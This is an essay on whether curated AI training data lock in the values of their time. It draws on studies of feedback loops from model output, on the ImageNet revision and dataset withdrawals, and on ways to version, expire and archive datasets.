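The three systems differ most in what happens when someone thinks the government is wrong. An American company that the FTC accuses of deception can take the case to court. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories point out that a policy statement lacks the force of law, so judges would decide for themselves what Section 5 means. They also cite *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2024 that the government may not decide "the right balance of private expression".

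This protection covers choices that many Americans would dislike. ICLE cites a case in which people accused the search engine Baidu of hiding pro-democracy material from users in the United States. A federal court in New York ruled for Baidu because selecting search results is an editorial judgement. A developer that wants its pictures to show an equal society can appeal to the same principle as a company that leaves out criticism of the Chinese government.

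Courts help only if somebody brings a case. A company that depends on federal contracts may change its model to please officials before any judge has reviewed the rule, and the public may never learn of the change.

In the EU, anyone who thinks a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a national regulator, and companies can challenge regulators' decisions in court. Once the high-risk rules apply, a rejected job applicant will be able to ask the company to explain what part the AI system played in the decision. She will have no general right to see the dataset, so she would probably depend on the regulator to discover that "hired" was a poor measure of "qualified".

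Chinese companies can formally request a review of an official decision or challenge it in court, but the courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Companies whose chatbots could influence public opinion also have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities, which gives them a strong reason not to dispute official decisions. A Chinese historian who thought the rules kept true statements out of training data could not freely publish those statements to prove it.

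## Whether curated data freeze the values of their time

A company, a government or voters could choose a picture of society that people later reject. If models trained on data that match that picture generate much of what people read, and later models are trained on that text, the picture could outlast the views behind it. This could happen even if the original choice was legitimate and popular.

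### Permanent, or only costly to reverse

The philosopher William MacAskill calls this danger "value lock-in" in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He compares history to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but which may then "cool, set, and become much harder to change" (quoted in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, Crooked Timber, 2022). MacAskill thinks the abolition of slavery might never have happened. If values had become fixed a few centuries earlier, they might have included the acceptance of slavery.

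People use the term "lock-in" for two claims. In its strong form, lock-in is permanent. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Value lock-in* defines it as a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered", and the economist Robin Hanson reads MacAskill in much the same way in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. In its weak form, people can still change the values, but only with great difficulty. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes a lock-in of this kind, where leaving an arrangement is so burdensome that people stay even as its benefits shrink.

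The LessWrong post *what is lock in* mentions one of MacAskill's historical examples, the Hundred Schools of Thought, a period in ancient China when many philosophies competed. Confucianism later became the official doctrine and kept that position, with interruptions, for most of the next two thousand years. This was lock-in only in the weak form, because it ended, but it still lasted longer than a dissenter could expect to live.

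MacAskill would prefer to remove the risk of lock-in entirely, but if some lock-in is unavoidable, he wants the surviving values to be "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory" (quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, 2023). On this view, a developer answering the objection has to show that the ideal in her dataset is a good one and that people could still change it.

### The value-lock argument

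Bender and colleagues raised a similar worry about language models. They used the term "value-lock" for the risk that technology built on these models keeps older, less inclusive ways of thinking in use. Social movements work partly by changing how people talk, and a model trained before such a change has learned only the earlier language.

Their example is Wikipedia's coverage of the Black Lives Matter movement. As the movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered more shootings of Black people and wrote the articles sooner after the events. They also created or updated articles about earlier shootings and connected them with the new ones. A developer who had kept an old copy of Wikipedia and added only articles about new events would therefore have missed the changes in how Wikipedia covered earlier ones.

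Collecting new text solves only part of the problem. Bender and her co-authors point out that news media often ignore peaceful protests and prefer dramatic or violent ones. A movement that gets little coverage leaves little text for a model to learn from.

The argument concerned huge collections of uncurated web text, and the paper recommends careful curation as part of the remedy. But a curated ideal also reflects the values of its time. A developer who assembled stories about families in 1995 to show an equal society might have given mothers careers as often as fathers. She probably would have included no married same-sex couples, since no country allowed them to marry. Ten years later her dataset would have looked old-fashioned in a way she hadn't considered, although it was progressive when she made it.

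A curator's selection rules could outlast the stories she chose. If her successors collect new text every year but keep only the kinds of family on her original list, they will exclude couples who don't fit it. Something like this happened when a reused word list removed harmless pages about gay people from the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. But a written list is easier to find and correct than a pattern that nobody chose.

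### What repeated selection does

The main danger of an old dataset is that the values used to select it carry over into later ones. A developer trains a model on selected data, people publish the model's output, the next dataset includes some of it, and somebody selects again by the same standard. The harm would be limited if each new dataset started afresh.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that in August 2026, about 24% of the pages that web crawlers can reach contained text written or edited by AI. They examined 5.1 million pages collected since 2019 and corrected for the errors of the programs that detect AI text. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

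People also select this output before it reaches a dataset. The image generator Midjourney offers users four pictures for each request, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like best. The public dataset JourneyDB consists of these chosen pictures. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove that if developers repeatedly train a model only on selected output, it ends up producing only the kinds of picture that the selectors like best, out of those it could produce at the start.

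When the selector chooses from a very large number of pictures each time, the share of any one kind changes as follows:

new share = old share × appeal of this kind / average appeal of all pictures

If a model produces pictures of women engineers and men engineers equally often, and the selector favours the pictures of women by 1.5 to 1, their share after one round is 0.5 × 1.5 / 1.25 = 60%. The table continues the calculation and adds two variations.

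| Round | Only selected output | Half selected output, half original 50/50 data | Only selected output, but the selector sees two pictures at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 69% | 57% | 60% |
| 5 | 88% | 59% | 74% |
| 10 | 98% | 59% | 89% |

In the first column, a mild preference becomes near-total dominance because each round starts from the previous round's result. When half the data is original, the share settles near 59%. Comparing fewer pictures at a time slows the drift but does not stop it.

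These figures are based on the assumptions that each new model reproduces its training data exactly, that there are only two kinds of picture, and that the selector's taste never changes. In practice, models make errors and users disagree with one another.

The same formula shows the difference between the two forms of lock-in. In the weak form, if the selector changes her mind after ten rounds and prefers the other kind by 1.5 to 1, it takes another ten rounds to get back to 50/50. But if the dataset holds only 1,000 pictures, after 18 rounds in one direction it will contain, on average, less than one picture of the unpopular kind. Once none are left, no change of taste can bring them back within a closed loop, though one person with an archive could add them from outside.

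Ferbach and colleagues also tested the theory on a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. In each round the model generated 50,000 pictures, and a program kept 2,500 of them. When the program favoured aeroplanes, the model produced almost nothing else after ten rounds. In another test, the program favoured any picture that an image classifier could identify with confidence. The categories' shares drifted apart, even though the program was not set to favour any category. The shares stayed roughly equal when two thirds of the training data were real pictures.

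A "quality" filter for text could cause the same drift among social groups if it scores one group's writing higher, as the reconstructed GPT-3 filter did with articles from wealthier schools. Ferbach and colleagues also note that the people who rated pictures for one such dataset were mostly from Western, educated and rich societies, so the loop would amplify the tastes of a narrow group.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) repeated the experiment with selectors who deliberately worked against the intended preference. Adding a limited amount of real data did not cancel their influence.

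With reweighing, the hiring firm sets the shares directly instead of preferring one record to another, so its dataset can't drift past the target. If the firm repeated the procedure each year, it would return to equal hiring rates for men and women every time. But this might freeze the target itself. The procedure would keep correcting only for sex, even if a later generation cared about caste or disability.

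### Where fresh data would come from

The steadier result in the second column depends on data from outside the loop. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) questions whether an AI-free record of human behaviour still exists, because people now write and make decisions with help from language models. Even text that a person typed may repeat what a chatbot suggested.

Developers can still find sources with relatively little AI text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI had written or edited text on 11.6% of pages from the best-connected websites in August 2026, compared with 27.5% on the least connected. The figure was about 6% for American government sites and for websites with university addresses. But a developer who relied on these sites would give more weight to established institutions, and new social movements usually begin elsewhere.

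Text from before 2022 contains almost no AI writing, so it is the safest protection against drift. It also can't contain any ideas people have had since. In the example of the engineers, mixing in original data holds the share near its starting point, whether or not that point is still worth keeping.

### Can the loop run through people's beliefs?

Besides selection, output can return to a model through users, who may adopt a chatbot's views and then repeat them in conversations from which the next version learns. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines this route. Its mathematical model uses the strong form of lock-in, an irreversible commitment to a belief, which in this case is false.

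In the model, many people try to estimate an unknown number. An AI system combines their estimates and reports the result, and they treat its report as independent evidence. But the report already includes their own earlier estimates, so they count the same evidence twice, and the system then learns from their exaggerated confidence. The group is certain to settle on a wrong answer if

number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

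Here a trust of 1 means treating another's estimate as equally reliable as one's own. With 100 users, a trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to meet the condition. A chatbot with millions of users does not automatically meet it, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows. Checking facts independently also works against the loop, and the researchers leave open which is stronger.

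They then simulated the process with 100 artificial users, all played by a small OpenAI language model. Each user stated an opinion on one of four questions from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, and then consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had read everybody's opinions. On all four questions, the opinions eventually clustered near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can produce agreement without any new evidence. However, the researchers had told the artificial users how much to trust the authority, and language models may be easier to sway than people.

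Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year, mostly in 2023. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages about morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo.

There was enough data to check three dates when the website switched to a new version of a model, and the trend in variety turned downward at each one. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users individually. All six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

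Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Something else may have changed on the same dates. People's messages to a chatbot are also a poor measure of their beliefs, and the study could not show that the new versions had learned from these users. The findings are consistent with a feedback loop, but they don't establish that one has locked in anybody's values.

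### Untouched data can lock in the past

People who favour altering data can reply that unaltered data also preserve the values of a particular time, as the firm's hiring records do.

When models learn from other models' output, the biases of the past may even get worse. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) built chains of image classifiers in which each model supplied the labels for the next. On two datasets of coloured digits, accuracy fell by 10–15% over 40 generations, and the models treated two groups, defined by colour, more and more unequally. In a chain trained on generated pictures of celebrities' faces, the smaller of two gender groups eventually disappeared from the output.

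Judging each classifier by its predecessor's labels would have hidden the problem. Measured that way, accuracy was close to 100% and the groups appeared to receive nearly equal treatment, because each model's mistakes had become the next one's ground truth. A firm could make the same mistake by auditing its hiring model against recent hires that an earlier version of the model chose.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, found a related effect in text. They repeatedly trained a small language model on short biographies it had written, without selecting the fairer ones, and tested how well it recognised the occupations of real men and women. After one round, the score for unequal treatment of the sexes rose from 13.2 to 15.8. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely moved, from 42.1% to 42.0%, so a developer who checked only general ability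 would have missed the change.

With another way of generating the biographies, however, the bias score rose to 18.8 in the second round and fell back to 13.5 by the fifth, when the model was doing no better than chance on the knowledge test. The model had half a billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models, so the experiment is a reason for concern about them but not a basis for predicting how they will behave.

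Not every feedback loop adds bias. *Data Feedback Loops* finds that how much bias grows depends on how closely a model's outputs resemble samples from its training data. The firm's 40-point gap would stay the same if its model recommended men and women at the recorded rates, but would change if the model always picked the more likely outcome for each sex.

Wyllie and colleagues also tried to correct the loop by choosing training examples so that each combination of group and label appeared about equally often, within a limited budget. This reduced unfairness in three of four image collections. In the fourth, the model that generated the faces had produced too few from most racial groups for the correction to work. Mixing in real data slowed the decline but also weakened the correction. The researchers used equal shares only to run the simulation, and they warn that no mixture of groups is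 neutrally or objectively best.

The reply therefore refutes the claim that unaltered data are free of lock-in, but it does not make a curated ideal any easier to change. It is also stronger for the firm's data than for web text, because the firm's new records come from its own model. People who have never used a given chatbot keep adding new ideas to the web, as Wikipedia's editors did during the growth of Black Lives Matter.

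### Do competing models dilute any one picture?

A single developer's ideal can't take over if other developers promote different ones. Suppose four companies each supply a quarter of the web's pictures of engineers, and all train their next models on the whole collection. Two favour pictures of women by 1.5 to 1, and two favour pictures of men by the same ratio. By Ferbach and colleagues' formula, the overall share of pictures showing women stays at 50% and returns there if disturbed.

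But if three of the four favour pictures of women, the share reaches 72% after five rounds and 85% after ten, and keeps rising toward 100%. The fourth company slows the change but doesn't stop it. Competition protects against lock-in only if the competitors want different things and neither side is much larger than the other.

Whether that is true today depends on the subject. American and Chinese developers work under very different official ideas of what a model should say about politics. On other subjects developers may agree much more, especially if they start from the same web text and hire people with similar views. *The social consequences of AI delegation* warns that when many people consult the same system, or different systems that behave alike, their decisions will be more similar than their actual preferences.

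Rivals can also spread a picture instead of diluting it, as American models did with phrases from Chinese state media.

### Can later training override earlier data?

Developers who regret an old dataset can train the model further on newer texts instead of starting again. Bender and colleagues doubted in 2021 that even large companies could afford to retrain their biggest models from scratch often enough to keep up with changing language, and suggested that further training on a smaller set of texts might help. This costs less than full retraining, but it also requires curation. Someone has to find texts that reflect the newer values and test whether the model has learned them.

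Such training changes behaviour. For example, Anthropic's experiment with a constitution written by the public produced a model that relied less on stereotypes. But it may not erase what a model learned earlier. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the benefit of stories about well-behaved AI systems survived later training. The influence of curated data could likewise persist after people no longer want it.

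Later training can also entrench a preference. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, pushes a model toward answers that people like and penalises it for moving far from its starting point. Ferbach and colleagues show that repeated selection can have the same effect, but with a penalty that shrinks each round and is a tenth as strong after ten rounds as after one. This result assumes that the selector has very many options and that nobody adds fresh data.

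*The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) predicts that a model's preferences will become harder to reverse as it grows more capable. One proposed test measures how much further training it takes to undo a particular refusal, and how much general ability the model loses in the process. If the loss grows sharply beyond some point, even a developer who wanted to remove old values would struggle to do so without weakening the model. Until researchers have tested this prediction, it should not count as evidence that retraining fails.

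How quickly a system updates may matter as much as whether it can. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, examined this with equations and simulations at Google DeepMind. They considered personal assistants that learn their users' values, not models trained on an altered dataset, but the problem of outdated values is similar. Each assistant keeps a running average of what its user has valued and pulls the user toward it. If social conditions change at a steady pace, the user ends up this many time steps behind:

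delay = (assistant's pull + assistant's updating speed) / (assistant's updating speed × user's own learning speed)

With the paper's standard settings (pull and updating speed both 0.1, user's learning speed 0.05), the delay is 40 steps. It would be 20 without any pull from the assistant, and 24 if the assistant kept its pull but updated five times as fast. Under steady change, people in this model never stop adapting, so the lock-in is of the weak kind, and faster updating removes most of the added delay.

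The calculation counts keeping up with social change as a benefit. But Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting a change can sometimes be a moral duty. A dataset that updates automatically would reflect any change in a society's values, including changes for the worse.

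## Revising datasets as social norms change

People who revise a dataset can err by keeping values that most people have given up, or by following every change in opinion, including the bad ones. The argument for revising regularly is that people in the past were often wrong about what a good society looks like, and the people who choose data today may be wrong too.

John Stuart Mill made this argument about opinions in chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859). Every age, he wrote, has held opinions that later ages found false or absurd, so people who silence a view because they are sure it is wrong are assuming that they can't be mistaken. He thought a belief deserves trust only if others have been free to refute it and have failed. People may still act on their best judgement without waiting for certainty, he argued, provided that others can keep challenging it.

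By this reasoning, the hiring firm can train its model on reweighed records today but should treat the weights as provisional. Mill's argument also implies that a curator should not delete every text that defends an older norm, because that would make it harder to discover if the newer norm is mistaken. If curators are fallible, they should revise their datasets and be able to undo each revision.

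A dataset that seems well chosen when it is made can seem badly chosen later. In 2007 the creators of Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of news photographs for testing facial recognition, emphasized its diversity because earlier sets mostly contained laboratory pictures. In 2019 a notice on its website warned against using it to judge commercial products, partly because it included too few people from many groups. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) suggests that the view of its diversity changed partly because researchers had shown that facial recognition works less well for some groups.

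### A century of stereotypes

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, measured how quickly such views change in American text. They used word vectors, the lists of numbers that Caliskan and colleagues studied, with a separate set for each decade from 1910 to 1990. For each decade they averaged the vectors of words such as "he" and "him", did the same for "she" and "her", and scored other words by their distance from the two averages:

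association with women = average distance from the men's vector − average distance from the women's vector

Occupations with equal numbers of men and women score about 0. A score of −0.05 corresponds to a workforce about 12% female, whichever decade the text comes from, so the researchers could compare decades.

From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average score for occupations moved steadily toward 0 as more women entered them. The adjectives associated with women changed little from one decade to the next, except for a sharp break between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement. Words about intelligence became more associated with women, especially after the 1960s, while words about appearance showed no clear trend. "Hysterical" was one of the five words most associated with women in 1920, but by 1990 it was no longer in the top 100.

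Some changes were for the worse. "Emotional" became more strongly associated with women. In *New York Times* articles, the link between Islam and words about terrorism grew after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A milder stereotype of Asian people replaced a hostile one, as the adjectives closest to Asian surnames changed from words like "barbaric" and "cruel" in 1910 to words like "passive" and "sensitive" by 1990.

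Published text from 1910 may not show what most people thought then, and the study can't establish that the women's movement caused the break. It does suggest that a dataset's values can go out of date within about ten years, after decades of little change. It also shows why a developer shouldn't simply copy the latest text, since updating news data in 2002 would have strengthened the association between Muslims and terrorism.

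### Revising ImageNet's categories of people

ImageNet, a picture collection whose insulting labels Prabhu and Birhane criticised, is a well-documented case of revision. In 2009, its creators took its categories from WordNet, a word database from the 1980s. They left out every category whose WordNet definition marked it as offensive, derogatory, pejorative or a slur, but many insults had no such mark and stayed in.

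ImageNet's categories of people attracted little public attention for ten years. In 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen published an essay about them, *Excavating AI*, which describes a photograph of a child in sunglasses filed in ImageNet under "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person". Crawford and Paglen also trained a model on only these categories and put it online as ImageNet Roulette, so that anyone could upload a photograph and see how the model labelled the person in it.

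*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes a review of ImageNet by a group that included some of its creators. Twelve graduate students from four countries read the names of all the categories of people, with instructions to flag a category as "unsafe" if it contained a slur or profanity, or if applying it wrongly might offend, as with religion or sexual orientation. The 1,593 categories they flagged therefore include "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist" as well as racist and sexual insults.

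The next step dealt with categories that a photograph can't show, such as "philanthropist". Paid online workers rated how easy it was to picture each remaining category, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). "Cashier" scored 4.20 and "job candidate" 2.64. The researchers recommended training models only on categories that scored at least 4.

| Stage of the review | Categories of people | Pictures |
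|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Without the "unsafe" categories | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| Without those that are hard to picture | 158 | 133,697 |

About 6% of the categories and 11% of the pictures were left. Online workers then labelled the people in these pictures by apparent gender, skin colour and age. The researchers did not want to publish these labels for individuals. Instead, they planned a tool that would let each user request pictures in chosen proportions, such as equal numbers of men and women. The first two steps removed material for everybody, but this one would let each user choose an ideal.

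Yang and colleagues called the 1,239 categories only temporarily safe, because words acquire new meanings, and planned to let users report unsafe ones. They noted that the pictures of a "mother" mostly showed women holding children. They also doubted whether "Queen of England" belonged among the categories that passed both tests, and Britain has had a king since 2022.

The review shows that curators are fallible, but it is weaker evidence that norms had changed. Peng and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that the labels would already have caused offence in 2009, and the creators' attempt to remove slurs that year supports this. They suggest that public concern had grown, that critical research had become easier to publish, and that researchers had begun to expect more of dataset creators. Flagging "orphan", however, probably reflects a newer worry about sorting people by how they look.

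The revision also affected fewer models than its size suggests. Most research with ImageNet used a subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which describe people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Models trained on that subset had therefore never learned the insulting labels.

### Old data persist after a revision

Correcting the official version of a dataset does not change existing copies. In April 2019, the creators of DukeMTMC, made from video of people on Duke University's campus, and Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, with about 10 million pictures of faces, withdrew them after critics objected that the people pictured had not consented. Peng and colleagues gathered papers that cited each collection or datasets derived from it, then examined a fifth of them. Among those published in 2020, they found 73 uses of DukeMTMC material and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M material, which implies several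 hundred across the full set.

All but one of the 73 used a dataset derived from DukeMTMC, so a researcher could easily have missed the withdrawal. Twenty public code repositories still offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Microsoft told the press that it had taken the collection down "because the research challenge is over", which gave users no reason to stop. These withdrawals concerned consent rather than outdated values, but copies of a dataset with outdated values would spread in the same way.

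Replacing part of a dataset is difficult too. Curators interviewed by Zhao and colleagues found that online sources disappear, and that replacing lost items can upset a balance they had built.

Old text also continues to affect a model after further training. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, researchers trained four language models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They then trained each model further on examples from particular years and tested it on news, Twitter and science tasks from different years. Each year between the original text and the test lowered scores by an average of 0.4 points, even when the further training used examples from the same year as the test. A one-year gap between the further training examples and the test lowered scores by 2.8 points.

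Later training therefore had about seven times the effect, but it did not cancel the effect of the original text. The loss from old text was also larger in these 1.5-billion-parameter models than in models with 20 million parameters, where it was close to zero. The tasks included summarising news and guessing a politician's party from tweets. They did not measure attitudes, so the results do not show how long a model keeps an outdated view of women or Muslims.

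Developers can also try to remove particular material from a finished model, a process called unlearning. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) found that retraining a model on some of the removed facts brought back most of the others, so the methods they tested had mostly hidden the information rather than removed it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) instead removed text about dangerous biology from the original training data, and the resulting models took much longer to learn it afterwards. Both papers deal with facts. A stereotype spread thinly over millions of sentences would probably be harder to find and remove, which makes retraining on revised data the safer method for anyone who can afford it.

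### Expiry dates, version records and museum labels

Hannah Davis, who works with machine learning, gave a talk at the Library of Congress in 2019 that she later expanded into the essay *A Dataset is a Worldview*. TechCentral.ie's *Checking AI bias is a job for the humans* (2020) quotes her conclusion: "Our datasets can and should have expiration dates." She sees no reason for people today to keep the values of the past, or for future generations to keep today's. Her example is ImageNet, where a search for "cell phone" returned flip phones.

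If a dataset has an expiry date, somebody has to decide whether to renew it, so old data can't stay in use merely because nobody has looked at them. But the date is hard to choose. The stereotypes that Garg and colleagues measured changed little for decades and then shifted quickly, so a fixed interval would sometimes cause needless reviews and sometimes be too long. A review prompted by an event, such as a new law or a wave of complaints, would fit that pattern better. An expiry date also has no effect on copies of the dataset unless their users know about it.

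*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends a new version number for every change to a dataset, and a permanent page that keeps the original description and any withdrawal report. But Peng and colleagues found that none of the 38 face datasets they checked had a permanent identifier, and in 42 of 446 cases they couldn't work out which dataset a paper had used. They want creators to announce a withdrawal wherever copies remain, and conferences to require researchers to check whether a dataset has been withdrawn. Dataset creators told them that such duties might discourage people from work that already earns little credit.

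Museums have long dealt with labels that later generations reject. Huang and Liem (2022), in *Social Inclusion in Curated Contexts*, describe a portrait by Simon Maris from about 1906 in the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam. The museum catalogued it in 1922 as "East Indian type. Oriental girl sitting in an armchair". In the 1970s a curator called it "Little Negress". After a public debate in 2015, the museum renamed it "Young Woman with a Fan". In 2020, research in the painter's family archives showed that the sitter was a 12-year-old called Isabella.

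The 2015 title was inoffensive, but it described a child as a young woman. Sensitivity to language removed the insult, and archival evidence then led to a better description. A curator who replaces an offensive dataset label with a bland one may similarly stop before finding an accurate one.

A museum can also display an old title beside an explanation. The Dutch National Museum of World Cultures takes a similar approach in *Words Matter*, a publication that combines essays with a list of terms the museum now considers derogatory. People can read both the term and the comment, but an image model that learns one label per picture can't use the comment. A language model could use it if developers added a date and a note to each old document, but they would have to test whether the model had learned that the term is outdated.

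### Revision by whoever holds power

If datasets are always open to revision, people in power can keep changing them to suit themselves. In George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, clerks rewrite old newspapers whenever the ruling party changes its position. Elon Musk's plan to have Grok rewrite human knowledge raises a similar fear. A government could also order changes to training data by announcing that social norms had changed.

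In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, clerks rewrite old records, destroy the originals and leave no sign of the change. A developer who publishes each version of a dataset, with the reasons for it, makes it possible for critics to object. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025), a proposal for retiring outdated tests of AI systems, would let government agencies, industry groups and public-interest groups withdraw a test, because its developers may have abandoned it. It asks these outside groups to be more transparent, since their motives differ from the developers'. The same rule would suit training data, though it would protect people only if they had some way to contest a decision.

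Refusing to revise is also an exercise of power. The Rijksmuseum's curators kept the title "Little Negress" for about 40 years, and nobody outside the museum could change it. A rule against revision would have preserved whichever title came first.

### Has a norm changed, or has a faction won?

Even an honest curator has to decide when a norm has changed, and counting opinions can give the wrong answer. Crawford and Paglen recall that the Library of Congress once catalogued books on gay and lesbian subjects under "Abnormal Sexual Relations, Including Sexual Crimes". The library changed the heading in 1972 after a long campaign by a task force of the American Library Association. Gay sex was still a crime in most American states then, so the campaigners were a faction, and a library that waited for majority opinion would have kept the heading for many more years.

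The library had a better reason to change the heading than the strength of the campaign. A catalogue should help readers find books, and the heading judged its subject instead of describing it. People who disapproved of homosexuality could have accepted this reason. Such reasons, or new facts such as Isabella's name, justify a revision even if nobody can show that social norms have changed.

Other revisions depend on disputed value judgments, such as whether hiring data should show equal results for men and women. Surveys can show whether support for a norm has spread and whether it has survived a change of government, which would suggest that the support is more than temporary. Mill's test also requires that the norm's opponents have been free to argue against it. A norm can pass all of these tests and still be wrong. Deciding who should make the final choice requires a legitimate procedure,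 such as a public vote on the rules for selecting data.

The ImageNet review treated anything that might offend as unsafe, so the researchers did not have to decide which complaints were justified. This is a cautious rule for a collection of pictures, where losing the category "orphan" does little harm. In a collection of text, the same rule would let any group remove a subject by objecting to it. The rule also only removes categories, unless people can argue for restoring them too.

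### Keeping the unaltered original

Keeping the original data makes mistakes in a revision easier to correct. If the firm stores its reweighing as a separate list of weights, it can delete the list and return to the original 100 records. After relabelling, 20 women count as hired, and nobody can tell which ten the firm really employed unless it kept the old labels. Without those labels, if the firm later wants to correct for disability instead of sex, it will have to start from the altered decisions.

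Keeping original datasets also makes it possible to criticize them. Crawford and Paglen could build ImageNet Roulette only because they had the pictures and labels. By the time they described the project in their essay, ImageNet's maintainers had taken its categories of people offline "for maintenance". If nobody had kept a copy, later researchers would have had to rely on other people's descriptions of the data used to train models.

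But keeping some original datasets does harm. DukeMTMC contains video of people who never agreed to be in it, and the child labelled a "failure" has reason to want that label deleted. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) describes a compromise, in which a withdrawn dataset remains available under restrictions for research, legal or historical purposes. For personal data, even restricted access may be too much, and it might be necessary to keep only a record of the categories and the number of pictures in each.

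An archive of earlier versions has no effect on models that developers have already trained, and keeping one doesn't settle which version they should use next. Its value depends on who controls it. A company that holds the only copy of its original data can delete that copy as easily as it can revise the public version, so an institution that the company doesn't control, such as a national library, should hold a second copy.
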